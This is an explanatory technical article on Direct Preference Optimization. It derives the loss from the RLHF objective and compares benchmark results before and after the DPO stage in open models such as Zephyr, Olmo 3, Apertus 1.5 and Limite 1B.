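# Direct Preference Optimization in practice: evidence on stability, cost and failure modes

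## What DPO trains on and what its loss does

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the more elaborate procedure that OpenAI had used to make GPT-3 follow instructions. The paper presented DPO as stable, light on computation and at least as good as RLHF with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm for RLHF. Groups that publish their models began using DPO in autumn 2023, and some still do. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on RLHF, gives the open models Olmo 3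 and LFM2, both from November 2025, as recent examples.

### Demonstrations, pairs and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because this product is tiny, programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. DPO uses only these log-probabilities from the model.

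Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT, and hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations and compare outputs. Imitating good answers doesn't teach the model which of its own habits are bad. Demonstrations are also expensive, since people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert one.

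A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) mention judgements from human annotators, other language models, and votes on public posts, where a highly upvoted Reddit comment is preferred to a poorly rated one. UltraFeedback, the dataset that gave them the best results, has about 61,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. A pair doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is, and as Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, DPO in its basic form doesn't distinguish between a slightly better answer and a vastly better one.

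To learn from such comparisons one needs an assumption about how they arise. RLHF and DPO normally both use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have applied since the 1950s to rank players from match results (chess ratings are a version of it). Each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

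$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on that fact.

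In RLHF the next step is to fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers typically take the SFT model and replace or extend its last layer so that it outputs a score instead of a next token. They then train it to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

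where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. This is ordinary classification: the loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the preferences that the judges actually expressed. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts here, with several ranked answers to a prompt.

### The sampling loop that DPO replaces

A reward model can score answers but cannot write them. PPO repeatedly uses these scores to update the model that writes the answers, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning.

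1. The policy writes an answer to a prompt. The prompts need no labels at this stage; InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000.
2. The reward model scores the finished answer.
3. The program subtracts a penalty at each token, in proportion to the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for that token and the reference model's. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually the SFT model.
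4. A second network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect from the answer as it stands at each token. The gap between the reward that followed and this estimate is the token's advantage.
5. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the loop starts again.

The name "proximal" refers to the last step. PPO divides each token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated the answer, and clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1. Ivison and colleagues set the band at 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the band, which discourages overly large updates (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes PPO as a clipped objective plus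 a learned value function.

Clipping only ties the policy to its own recent past. Many small steps can still add up to a long journey, which is why RLHF also penalises distance from the frozen reference. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

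Here the average is over answers sampled from the policy. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so its scores mean little if the policy's answers are very different. Without the penalty, the policy can also end up producing a single high-scoring answer instead of varied ones.

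Put together, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where beta ($\beta$) sets the price of leaving the reference. PPO approaches this maximum by trial and error, with four networks in play (policy, reference, reward model, value model) and a great deal of slow text generation. It learns on-policy, from answers that the policy has just written. DPO in its original form is offline: it trains on a fixed set of pairs, whose answers may well come from other models.

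### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective and solve it on paper. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, both terms fit inside one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator does not add up to 1 over all possible answers, as probabilities must. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and leaves behind a term, $-\log Z(x)$, that does not depend on the policy. What remains is a true KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the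 best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy is thus the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and beta controls how sharply. Suppose the reference model can give only two answers, both equally likely, and one has a reward 0.1 higher than the other. With beta at 1, the better answer gets 52.5% of the probability. With beta at 0.1 it gets 73%, and with beta at 0.01 it gets more than 99.99%.

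The formula was known before DPO. It was hard to use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. It cancels. The probability of a preference then involves nothing but the optimal policy and the reference. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum, and asking it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

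$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_c) - \beta \log \rho(y_r)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the ratio between the trained model's probability of an answer and the reference model's.

The DPO loss has the same formula as the reward-model loss, but with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the reward model's score. This quantity is called the implicit reward, which is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. Computing the loss for a pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each of the two models, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

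Rafailov and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to the implicit form does not exclude any preferences or optimal policies that a reward function could produce. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. Each family of such equivalent functions contains exactly one of the implicit form, provided the reference gives every answer a probability above zero.

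DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds only in an idealised case. It assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, which cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers and that there is enough data to determine the preferences. A real dataset contains only two of the many possible answers to each prompt, and DPO's loss is computed only on those two, whereas PPO's penalty applies to the answers the current policy generates.

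Beta influences how far DPO moves the model from the reference model, but it doesn't set a hard limit. Lambert describes DPO as stepping towards the solution that the dataset and beta imply, so that beta fixes the KL distance in advance. But when each pair occurs once, with one label, the loss keeps falling however wide the margin becomes, so the learning rate and the number of steps also affect that distance.

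### What a training step does

The gradient shows which way a step moves the model. Writing $\hat r$ for the implicit reward,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\, w \,\nabla_\theta \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)$$

(The DPO paper's appendix has the two answers swapped in its version of this derivation. The form above is the one in its main text, and Lambert's longhand derivation arrives at it too.)

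The bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, scales this push. Lambert labels it "how wrong". It approaches 1 when the implicit reward ranks the rejected answer far above the chosen one, and 0 when it ranks the chosen answer far above the rejected one. At the first step the trained model and the reference are identical, so every margin is 0, every weight is 0.5 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693.

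Partway through training with beta at 0.1, a pair might have log-probability ratios of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model then assigns the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference does, and the rejected answer about one twentieth. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5 and the modeled probability of the recorded preference is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%. The loss is $-\log 0.622$, about 0.474. The pair's gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.378, which is roughly three quarters of its initial value of 0.5.

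With the same two ratios, beta changes the picture a good deal:

| Beta | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.488 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.076 |

With beta at 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the loss on the pair is already close to zero. At 0.01, which Ivison and colleagues chose, the loss has barely fallen, and training on the pair will keep changing the model until it is much further from the reference. A small beta therefore permits more departure even though the DPO loss contains no separate penalty term. Beta also multiplies the whole gradient, but that matters less than it seems to, because common optimisers rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients.

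The loss depends only on the margin, so log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one would give the same loss of 0.474, even though the chosen answer has become less likely.

The weight is also the only part of the gradient that depends on the reference model, because the reference is frozen and its log-probabilities drop out of the bracket when one differentiates. Without the weight, nothing limits how far training pushes the model. Rafailov and colleagues tried essentially this with a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, with no reference and no weighting by error. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts consisted largely of the word "when", repeated. They print only a couple of samples, but the failure was severe enough that they left the baseline out of their summarisation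 and dialogue comparisons.

### The tests

A falling loss shows that the model is learning to separate the preferred response from the rejected one in each pair. Other tests are needed to determine whether its answers have improved, and five of them recur in work on DPO.

- AlpacaEval asks a judge model, typically GPT-4, whether it prefers the tested model's answers to a baseline's, and reports the win rate. Version 2 has a length-controlled form that corrects for the judge's taste for long answers.
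- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems with numerical answers.
- TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Ivison and colleagues report the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong high-school students with 15 problems per paper, each with a whole-number answer.

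### Three meanings of "stable"

The abstract of the DPO paper calls RLHF "often unstable" and DPO "stable". "Stable" can mean at least three things: that a training run does not diverge, that a method's results vary little across settings and random seeds (the numbers that fix chance elements such as the order of the data), or that the quality of the answers does not fall as training continues. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

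DPO's design bears most directly on divergence. Rafailov and colleagues trace part of PPO's instability to the normalising term that cancels in DPO. Leaving this term out of PPO's reward does not change the best policy, but it can make the gradient estimates very noisy. A value model can compensate if it learns well enough. When Ivison and colleagues tried to speed PPO up by generating answers in larger batches, training became severely unstable because the value model was not learning fast enough to supply reliable advantages. They fixed this by computing the values from the newest version of the model. Some of their PPO runs also collapsed entirely when training went beyond one pass over the prompts. DPO has no value model and no sampling loop, so it cannot fail in these ways. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) seems to refer to the same advantage when it credits DPO with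 "improving training stability", since the sentence is about dropping the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

Reports differ on how much tuning DPO needs. Rafailov and colleagues report good results with "virtually no tuning". Lambert recalls that it took people until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work well, including surprisingly low learning rates. Ivison and colleagues tried three values of beta and three learning rates before settling on theirs. PPO is also sensitive to its settings. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, lowering the KL coefficient caused large drops in overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but did much less harm with a 70-billion-parameter one.

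The loss curve does not show when further training lowers quality, and a single test may not either. Ivison and colleagues continued one PPO run for three passes over the prompts. Its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but its IFEval score peaked after half a pass and its GSM8K score after one, and both then fell. The DPO paper has a milder case. A caption describes DPO's advantage in dialogue as "fairly stable over the course of training", but the discussion section raises overoptimisation as a possible explanation for a slight decrease in the same plot. Overoptimisation means that further training on a preference signal makes the answers worse by the standard the signal was meant to represent.

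## Results in open chat, instruction and reasoning models

Developers usually run DPO as one of several training stages. Some open projects publish test scores for the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from just before and just after the DPO stage, so readers can compare them to see what DPO added. In 2023 the gains were mainly in chat. Since 2025 developers have also used DPO to improve mathematics and programming, and they differ on whether to run it before or after reinforcement learning.

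### Chat models in 2023

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, built a chat model without human annotation from Mistral 7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. Then they ran DPO for three passes over UltraFeedback, with beta at 0.1. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring of the dataset's four answers with a randomly chosen one of the other three.

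The resulting model, Zephyr-7B, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, trained using RLHF with human preferences, scored 6.86. On the first version of AlpacaEval, Llama 2 Chat had the higher win rate, 92.7% against 90.6%, though the gap is within two standard deviations.

DPO does not account for all of Zephyr's MT-Bench score. Mistral's own chat version of the same base model already scored 6.84, level with the much larger Llama 2 Chat. Zephyr's half-point lead over that model reflects its dialogue data as well as its preference pairs. The paper also compares Zephyr with Xwin-LM 7B, one of the few open models at the time trained with PPO. Xwin-LM scored 6.19, but it was built on Llama 2, so the two models differ in much more than the algorithm.

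Zephyr's other skills did not obviously suffer. It had the best scores of the 7-billion-parameter models compared on four multiple-choice tests, including 61.4% on MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects. It remained much worse than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding. Tunstall and colleagues also ran DPO on the base model without supervised fine-tuning first. That model learned nothing useful from the pairs and did very badly on both chat tests.

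Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applied almost the same DPO recipe to their Tülu 2 models. They tested each model before and after DPO, which makes the comparison cleaner. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 86.6% to 95.1% and the MT-Bench score from 7.49 to 7.89. Most other scores moved little, with the clear exception of TyDiQA, a test of question answering in many languages, where scores fell. The preference data were mostly in English.

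GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback and also judged MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so some of the improvement in both results may come from learning GPT-4's preferences. Tests with answers that a program can check are more convincing evidence of improvement, and they became standard as open developers turned to reasoning.

### DPO between imitation and reinforcement learning

*Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) uses DPO as the second of three training stages, after SFT and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against test cases, and the model receives a reward if the answer passes. Unlike RLHF, RLVR needs no reward model.

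Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, kept that order in *Olmo 3*. They trained two kinds of model at 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Using DPO on the Think models was unusual, since most developers of open reasoning models at the time skipped preference training. Ettinger and colleagues had found that training their model further to imitate a strong model's reasoning made it worse. So they turned the same kind of material into preference pairs, with Qwen3 32B supplying the preferred answers and the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B supplying the rejected ones.

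The table gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. The last column shows Olmo 3.1, which the team made by extending the same reinforcement learning run from 750 to 2,300 steps. LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles. MATH contains competition problems that are mostly easier than those in AIME. IFBench is similar to IFEval but uses types of instruction that the developers reserved for testing.

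| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO added 4.5 points on AIME 2025 and 6.1 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 1.8 and 1.6 from the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Neither score depends on a judge's preferences. The MMLU score did not change, which is plausible for a stage that supplies little new knowledge.

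Instruction following got worse after DPO. IFEval fell by 3.3 points, although another table in the same paper shows a fall of only 1.4 (from 83.7 to 82.3), so the size of the loss is uncertain. The decline itself is more certain, because IFBench also fell, and both scores fell in the 7-billion-parameter Think model too. This is a little surprising, because Qwen3 32B, which generated the chosen answers, scores 87.4 on IFEval, while the model that generated the rejected answers scores 62.3. The pairs also included prompts with explicit constraints. Reinforcement learning, which directly rewarded the model for meeting such constraints, more than made up the loss.

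On AlpacaEval, by contrast, DPO raised the score by 9.5 points, but reinforcement learning then erased the gain. After 2,300 steps the score was exactly what it had been after SFT, even though the reinforcement learning data included general chat, judged by a language model.

The smaller Think model's only loss in mathematics was on MATH, where its score fell from 94.4 to 92.4 after DPO, then rose to 95.1 after reinforcement learning. These figures are means of three runs, and repeated runs on MATH typically differ by only about a quarter of a point, so random variation in testing is unlikely to explain the drop. In the DPO stage, the model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 67.8 to 75.1 and its AIME 2025 score from 57.6 to 62.7, so MATH alone would have been a poor guide to DPO's effect on its mathematics.

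DPO made a bigger difference to the Instruct models. At 32 billion parameters, it raised MATH from 74.4 to 86.6, AIME 2025 from 8.2 to 23.3 and AlpacaEval from 42.2 to 69.7. These models started from much lower scores, so they had more room to improve. After DPO, the 32-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on both mathematics tests than Qwen3 32B without its reasoning mode, the model that had written many of the chosen answers. Reinforcement learning then raised AIME 2025 to 57.9, a much larger gain than DPO's, but AlpacaEval fell to 59.8. The 7-billion-parameter version shows a similar pattern, with AlpacaEval rising from 21.8 to 43.3 after DPO and falling to 40.9 after reinforcement learning. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 20.0 to 18.8 after DPO, then rose to 29.5 after reinforcement learning.

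All of these numbers probably overstate DPO's performance a little. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and amounts of data, and picked their checkpoints partly using the same suite of tests. Choosing the best of several attempts by its test score tends to overstate its quality. The same applies to reinforcement learning where they selected its checkpoints this way, as they did for the Instruct models.

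### Whether DPO helps the reinforcement learning that follows

Scores after successive stages cannot show whether DPO was necessary, because reinforcement learning might have reached the same scores without it. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Think model by running 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from both the SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint.

The team filtered the training prompts separately for each starting model. The model wrote eight answers to every prompt, and the team discarded prompts it solved six or more times, since a model learns little from problems it already gets right. The table shows the average over ten tests and some of the individual scores.

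| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | ZebraLogic | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 69.6 | 67.8 | 57.9 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 75.1 | 60.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 63.1 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 62.9 | 82.3 |

After reinforcement learning, the model that had gone through DPO averaged 2.2 points higher than the one that had only gone through SFT. Ettinger and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "yields greater improvements" after DPO than directly after SFT, but it raised the DPO model's average by 1.4 points and the SFT model's by 1.8. The DPO model had led by about 2.6 points before reinforcement learning, so it kept most of its lead.

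How much weight can these differences carry? Each figure comes from a single run. The paper gives the usual run-to-run variation for most of the tests, and if the tests vary independently, the ten-test average should have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 points. The 2.2-point lead is far outside that range. The difference between the two gains is well within it, so the experiment gives no reason to think that reinforcement learning works either better or worse after DPO. (The calculation covers variation in testing only. Repeating the training could move the results further.)

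DPO alone also beat reinforcement learning alone on this average, 72.7 to 71.9, even though DPO needs no sampling during training. However, the reinforcement learning run was only 1,000 steps, compared with the 2,300 that the team later ran on the larger model.

Results varied a good deal by test. On ZebraLogic and IFEval, the SFT and DPO starting points led to almost the same score after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, reinforcement learning brought the SFT model nearly to the score the DPO model had before reinforcement learning. Scores on AlpacaEval, which is not in the ten-test average, hardly improved with reinforcement learning, and the DPO model kept its lead. Reinforcement learning lowered the DPO model's scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench by a point or two.

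The difference in training prompts does not appear to explain the result. The DPO model had solved more problems beforehand, so it trained on a harder selection. When the team also trained the SFT model on those prompts, it performed about the same as before.

The head start may come from the DPO model's ability to solve more problems when given several attempts. Ettinger and colleagues measured how often each model solves an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 tries, and the DPO model did better than the SFT model throughout that range. It did so even though its answers varied less, which might be expected to lower its chances over many tries. They cite earlier work suggesting that RLVR, under some conditions, mostly teaches a model to solve reliably the problems it already solves occasionally. If so, starting from the DPO model would give RLVR more such problems to improve on.

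### DPO after reinforcement learning

In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) reversed the order, running SFT first, then RLVR, then DPO. Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. The team used mainly online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training. For each prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote 12 answers, another language model scored them, and the best and worst became the preference pair.

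With the 70-billion-parameter model, online DPO alone produced short, brittle answers. The team therefore ran offline DPO first, on pairs from a pool of 24 other models, and then online DPO. The DPO column for the larger model covers both stages. BBH consists of difficult reasoning tasks and HumanEval of short programming exercises. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly.

| Test | 8B SFT | 8B RLVR | 8B DPO | 70B SFT | 70B RLVR | 70B DPO |
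|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.8 | 66.6 | 70.7 | 75.1 | 72.0 | 77.2 |
| MATH | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 38.0 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| BBH | 67.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 72.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| HumanEval | 85.3 | 86.0 | 83.2 | 89.6 | 91.8 | 88.6 |
| IFEval | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| BFCL | 32.2 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 56.0 |
| Average, 37 development tests | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
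| Average, 6 held-out tests | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 53.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 |

On the development tests, DPO added 5.5 and 5.9 points to the two models' averages, about two to three times as much as reinforcement learning. The gains in chat and tool use were especially large. But DPO's gains were smaller on six other tests, which Xu and colleagues never used to choose a checkpoint. There it added 2.4 points to the smaller model and only 0.7 to the larger one, whereas reinforcement learning added 2.0 and 2.5.

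Two explanations seem possible. Tuning on the development tests may have inflated the scores there. The difference may also arise because none of the held-out tests measures chat, instruction following or tool use, where the larger model in particular gained most. The averages alone are not enough to separate these explanations. Most of the smaller model's held-out gain comes from AGIEval, a collection of exam questions on which it improved by ten points. The larger model lost 3.8 points on a corrected version of GSM8K and 8.5 on BBH.

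DPO may also have accounted for more of the improvement than it would have in a sequence with longer reinforcement learning. The smaller model trained with RLVR for 480 steps and the larger one for 180. Scores were still rising when the run stopped, particularly for the smaller model.

For instruction following, Xu and colleagues compared several ways of further training the same 8-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint. Multi-IF extends IFEval-style instructions to longer conversations and several languages.

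| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| RLVR | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| RLVR, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO matched reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on IFEval, even though the judge rated only the helpfulness of each answer and no program checked the constraints. Offline DPO did not improve IFEval scores, which is consistent with the flat or falling scores of the Olmo models. Running online DPO after RLVR was better than either alone. The team did not test the reverse order, so there is no evidence in the table that the order they used is better.

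DPO also improved Apertus 1.5's answers when the model reasoned at length first, although the team kept this reasoning mode off throughout the DPO stage. With the mode on, the average over 15 development tests rose by 4.2 points in the smaller model and 6.6 in the larger one. However, the smaller model's reasoning-mode score on HumanEval, a programming test, had already fallen from 51.4 to 38.0 during reinforcement learning, and it fell again to 32.6 after DPO.

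The team ended with preference training because reinforcement learning had shortened the larger model's chat answers from an average of 367 tokens to 253. The average rose to 495 in the DPO stage, and some of the gain on AlpacaEval may come from the judge's bias toward longer answers. But the share of answers with broken output also fell, from 10.6% to 3.3%, which that bias does not explain.

The smaller model then went through one more short training stage, in which a judge used the project's published charter to comment on the model's answers, and the model learned from those comments. This raised its AlpacaEval score by another ten points but lowered its MATH score by about three, so later training again weakened some of the skills that DPO had built up.

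### How the token limit changes the result

Results from a very small model suggest caution in reading stage-by-stage scores. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model almost entirely for mathematics. After pretraining, they used distillation, training the model to reproduce VibeThinker-3B's probabilities for each next token, on 5.5 million solutions with about 26 billion tokens.

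The team then did a short DPO run of 140 updates with 128 pairs each, or about 18,000 pairs. The pairs were the mathematical part of the set that Ettinger and colleagues had built for Olmo 3. After DPO, the team ran reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers.

Prignano and colleagues tested the checkpoints on seven sets of problems, from AIME to questions based on recent research papers, first with answers limited to 61,440 tokens and then with a limit of 126,976. The averages in the table are calculated from the scores they list for the seven sets. BeyondAIME is a set of problems harder than those in AIME.

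| Measure | Distillation | DPO | First RL run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven tests, shorter limit | 56.3 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Average of seven tests, longer limit | 57.9 | 65.7 | 65.1 |
| AIME 2026, shorter limit | 81.7 | 83.5 | 87.5 |
| AIME 2026, longer limit | 81.8 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| BeyondAIME, shorter limit | 57.2 | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| BeyondAIME, longer limit | 59.4 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Average answer length, longer limit | 36,500 | 47,200 | 28,700 |

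With the longer limit, the DPO checkpoint improved on all seven tests, by 4.2 to 9.5 points, and reinforcement learning then added nothing on average. With the shorter limit, the same checkpoint improved on three tests and got worse on four. DPO therefore appeared to give no benefit on average, and all the gain seemed to come from reinforcement learning.

The answer lengths suggest why. DPO made the model's reasoning almost a third longer on average, so on a hard problem the model could reach the shorter limit before giving a final answer, and unfinished answers count as wrong. Reinforcement learning under the shorter limit taught the model to finish in time. It cut the average length by about 40% with almost no loss of accuracy, a large saving for anyone who pays per token. But the mathematical ability itself seems to have come largely from the DPO stage.

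Prignano and colleagues used different settings for the number of simultaneous requests in the two sets of tests, which could affect the scores slightly. More importantly, they did not run reinforcement learning directly from the distilled model, so we can't tell whether that would have reached the same accuracy without DPO. The final model went through another run of reinforcement learning, two short rounds of SFT and a last run of reinforcement learning. It reached 94.0 on AIME 2026 under the longer limit, less than three points above the DPO checkpoint. The later stages made a bigger difference on BeyondAIME, where the score rose from 66.0 to 74.3.

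### The choice of order

None of these three projects trained the same model in both orders, so the evidence for either order is indirect. Some of it concerns how the last stage affects gains from the stage before it.

Chat scores tend to fall when reinforcement learning comes last. AlpacaEval fell after RLVR in three of the four Olmo 3 models, by as much as 9.9 points in the larger Instruct model, and rose by 1.5 points in the smaller Think model. Scores in mathematics and instruction following mostly rose. When DPO comes last, as in Apertus 1.5, chat and tool use gain the most, but a few of the skills that reinforcement learning had improved decline. In the larger Apertus model, BBH and HumanEval scores fell during the DPO stage, while MATH rose by seven points.

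The two placements also serve different purposes. Ettinger and colleagues, and later Prignano and colleagues, used pairs that contrast good reasoning with poor reasoning to get a stronger starting model for reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues used a judge's helpfulness ratings to repair the style of a model that had learned to pass automatic checks. It would be reasonable to follow the developers' placement for each kind of DPO. One could also run both, with reasoning pairs before reinforcement learning and helpfulness pairs after it, but none of the three teams tried this.

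### Recipes without DPO

Many developers of reasoning models don't use DPO. Ettinger and colleagues cite OpenThoughts3 and s1 as open projects that relied on SFT alone, and SmolLM3 as a rare one that used DPO, though without reinforcement learning. They attribute the omission to people seeing preference training as a way to align models with human values and preferences rather than to make them more capable.

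The Chinese company DeepSeek took a different and influential approach with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without SFT, and the model learned to reason at length. Ettinger and colleagues released an RL-Zero version of Olmo 3 that follows this approach, mainly so that researchers could study how pretraining data affect reinforcement learning. Its AIME scores rose steeply within the first few hundred steps. A model can evidently learn this kind of reasoning without preference pairs if its pretraining has prepared it. An early Olmo base model with too little reasoning data did not learn to produce longer and more complex reasoning.

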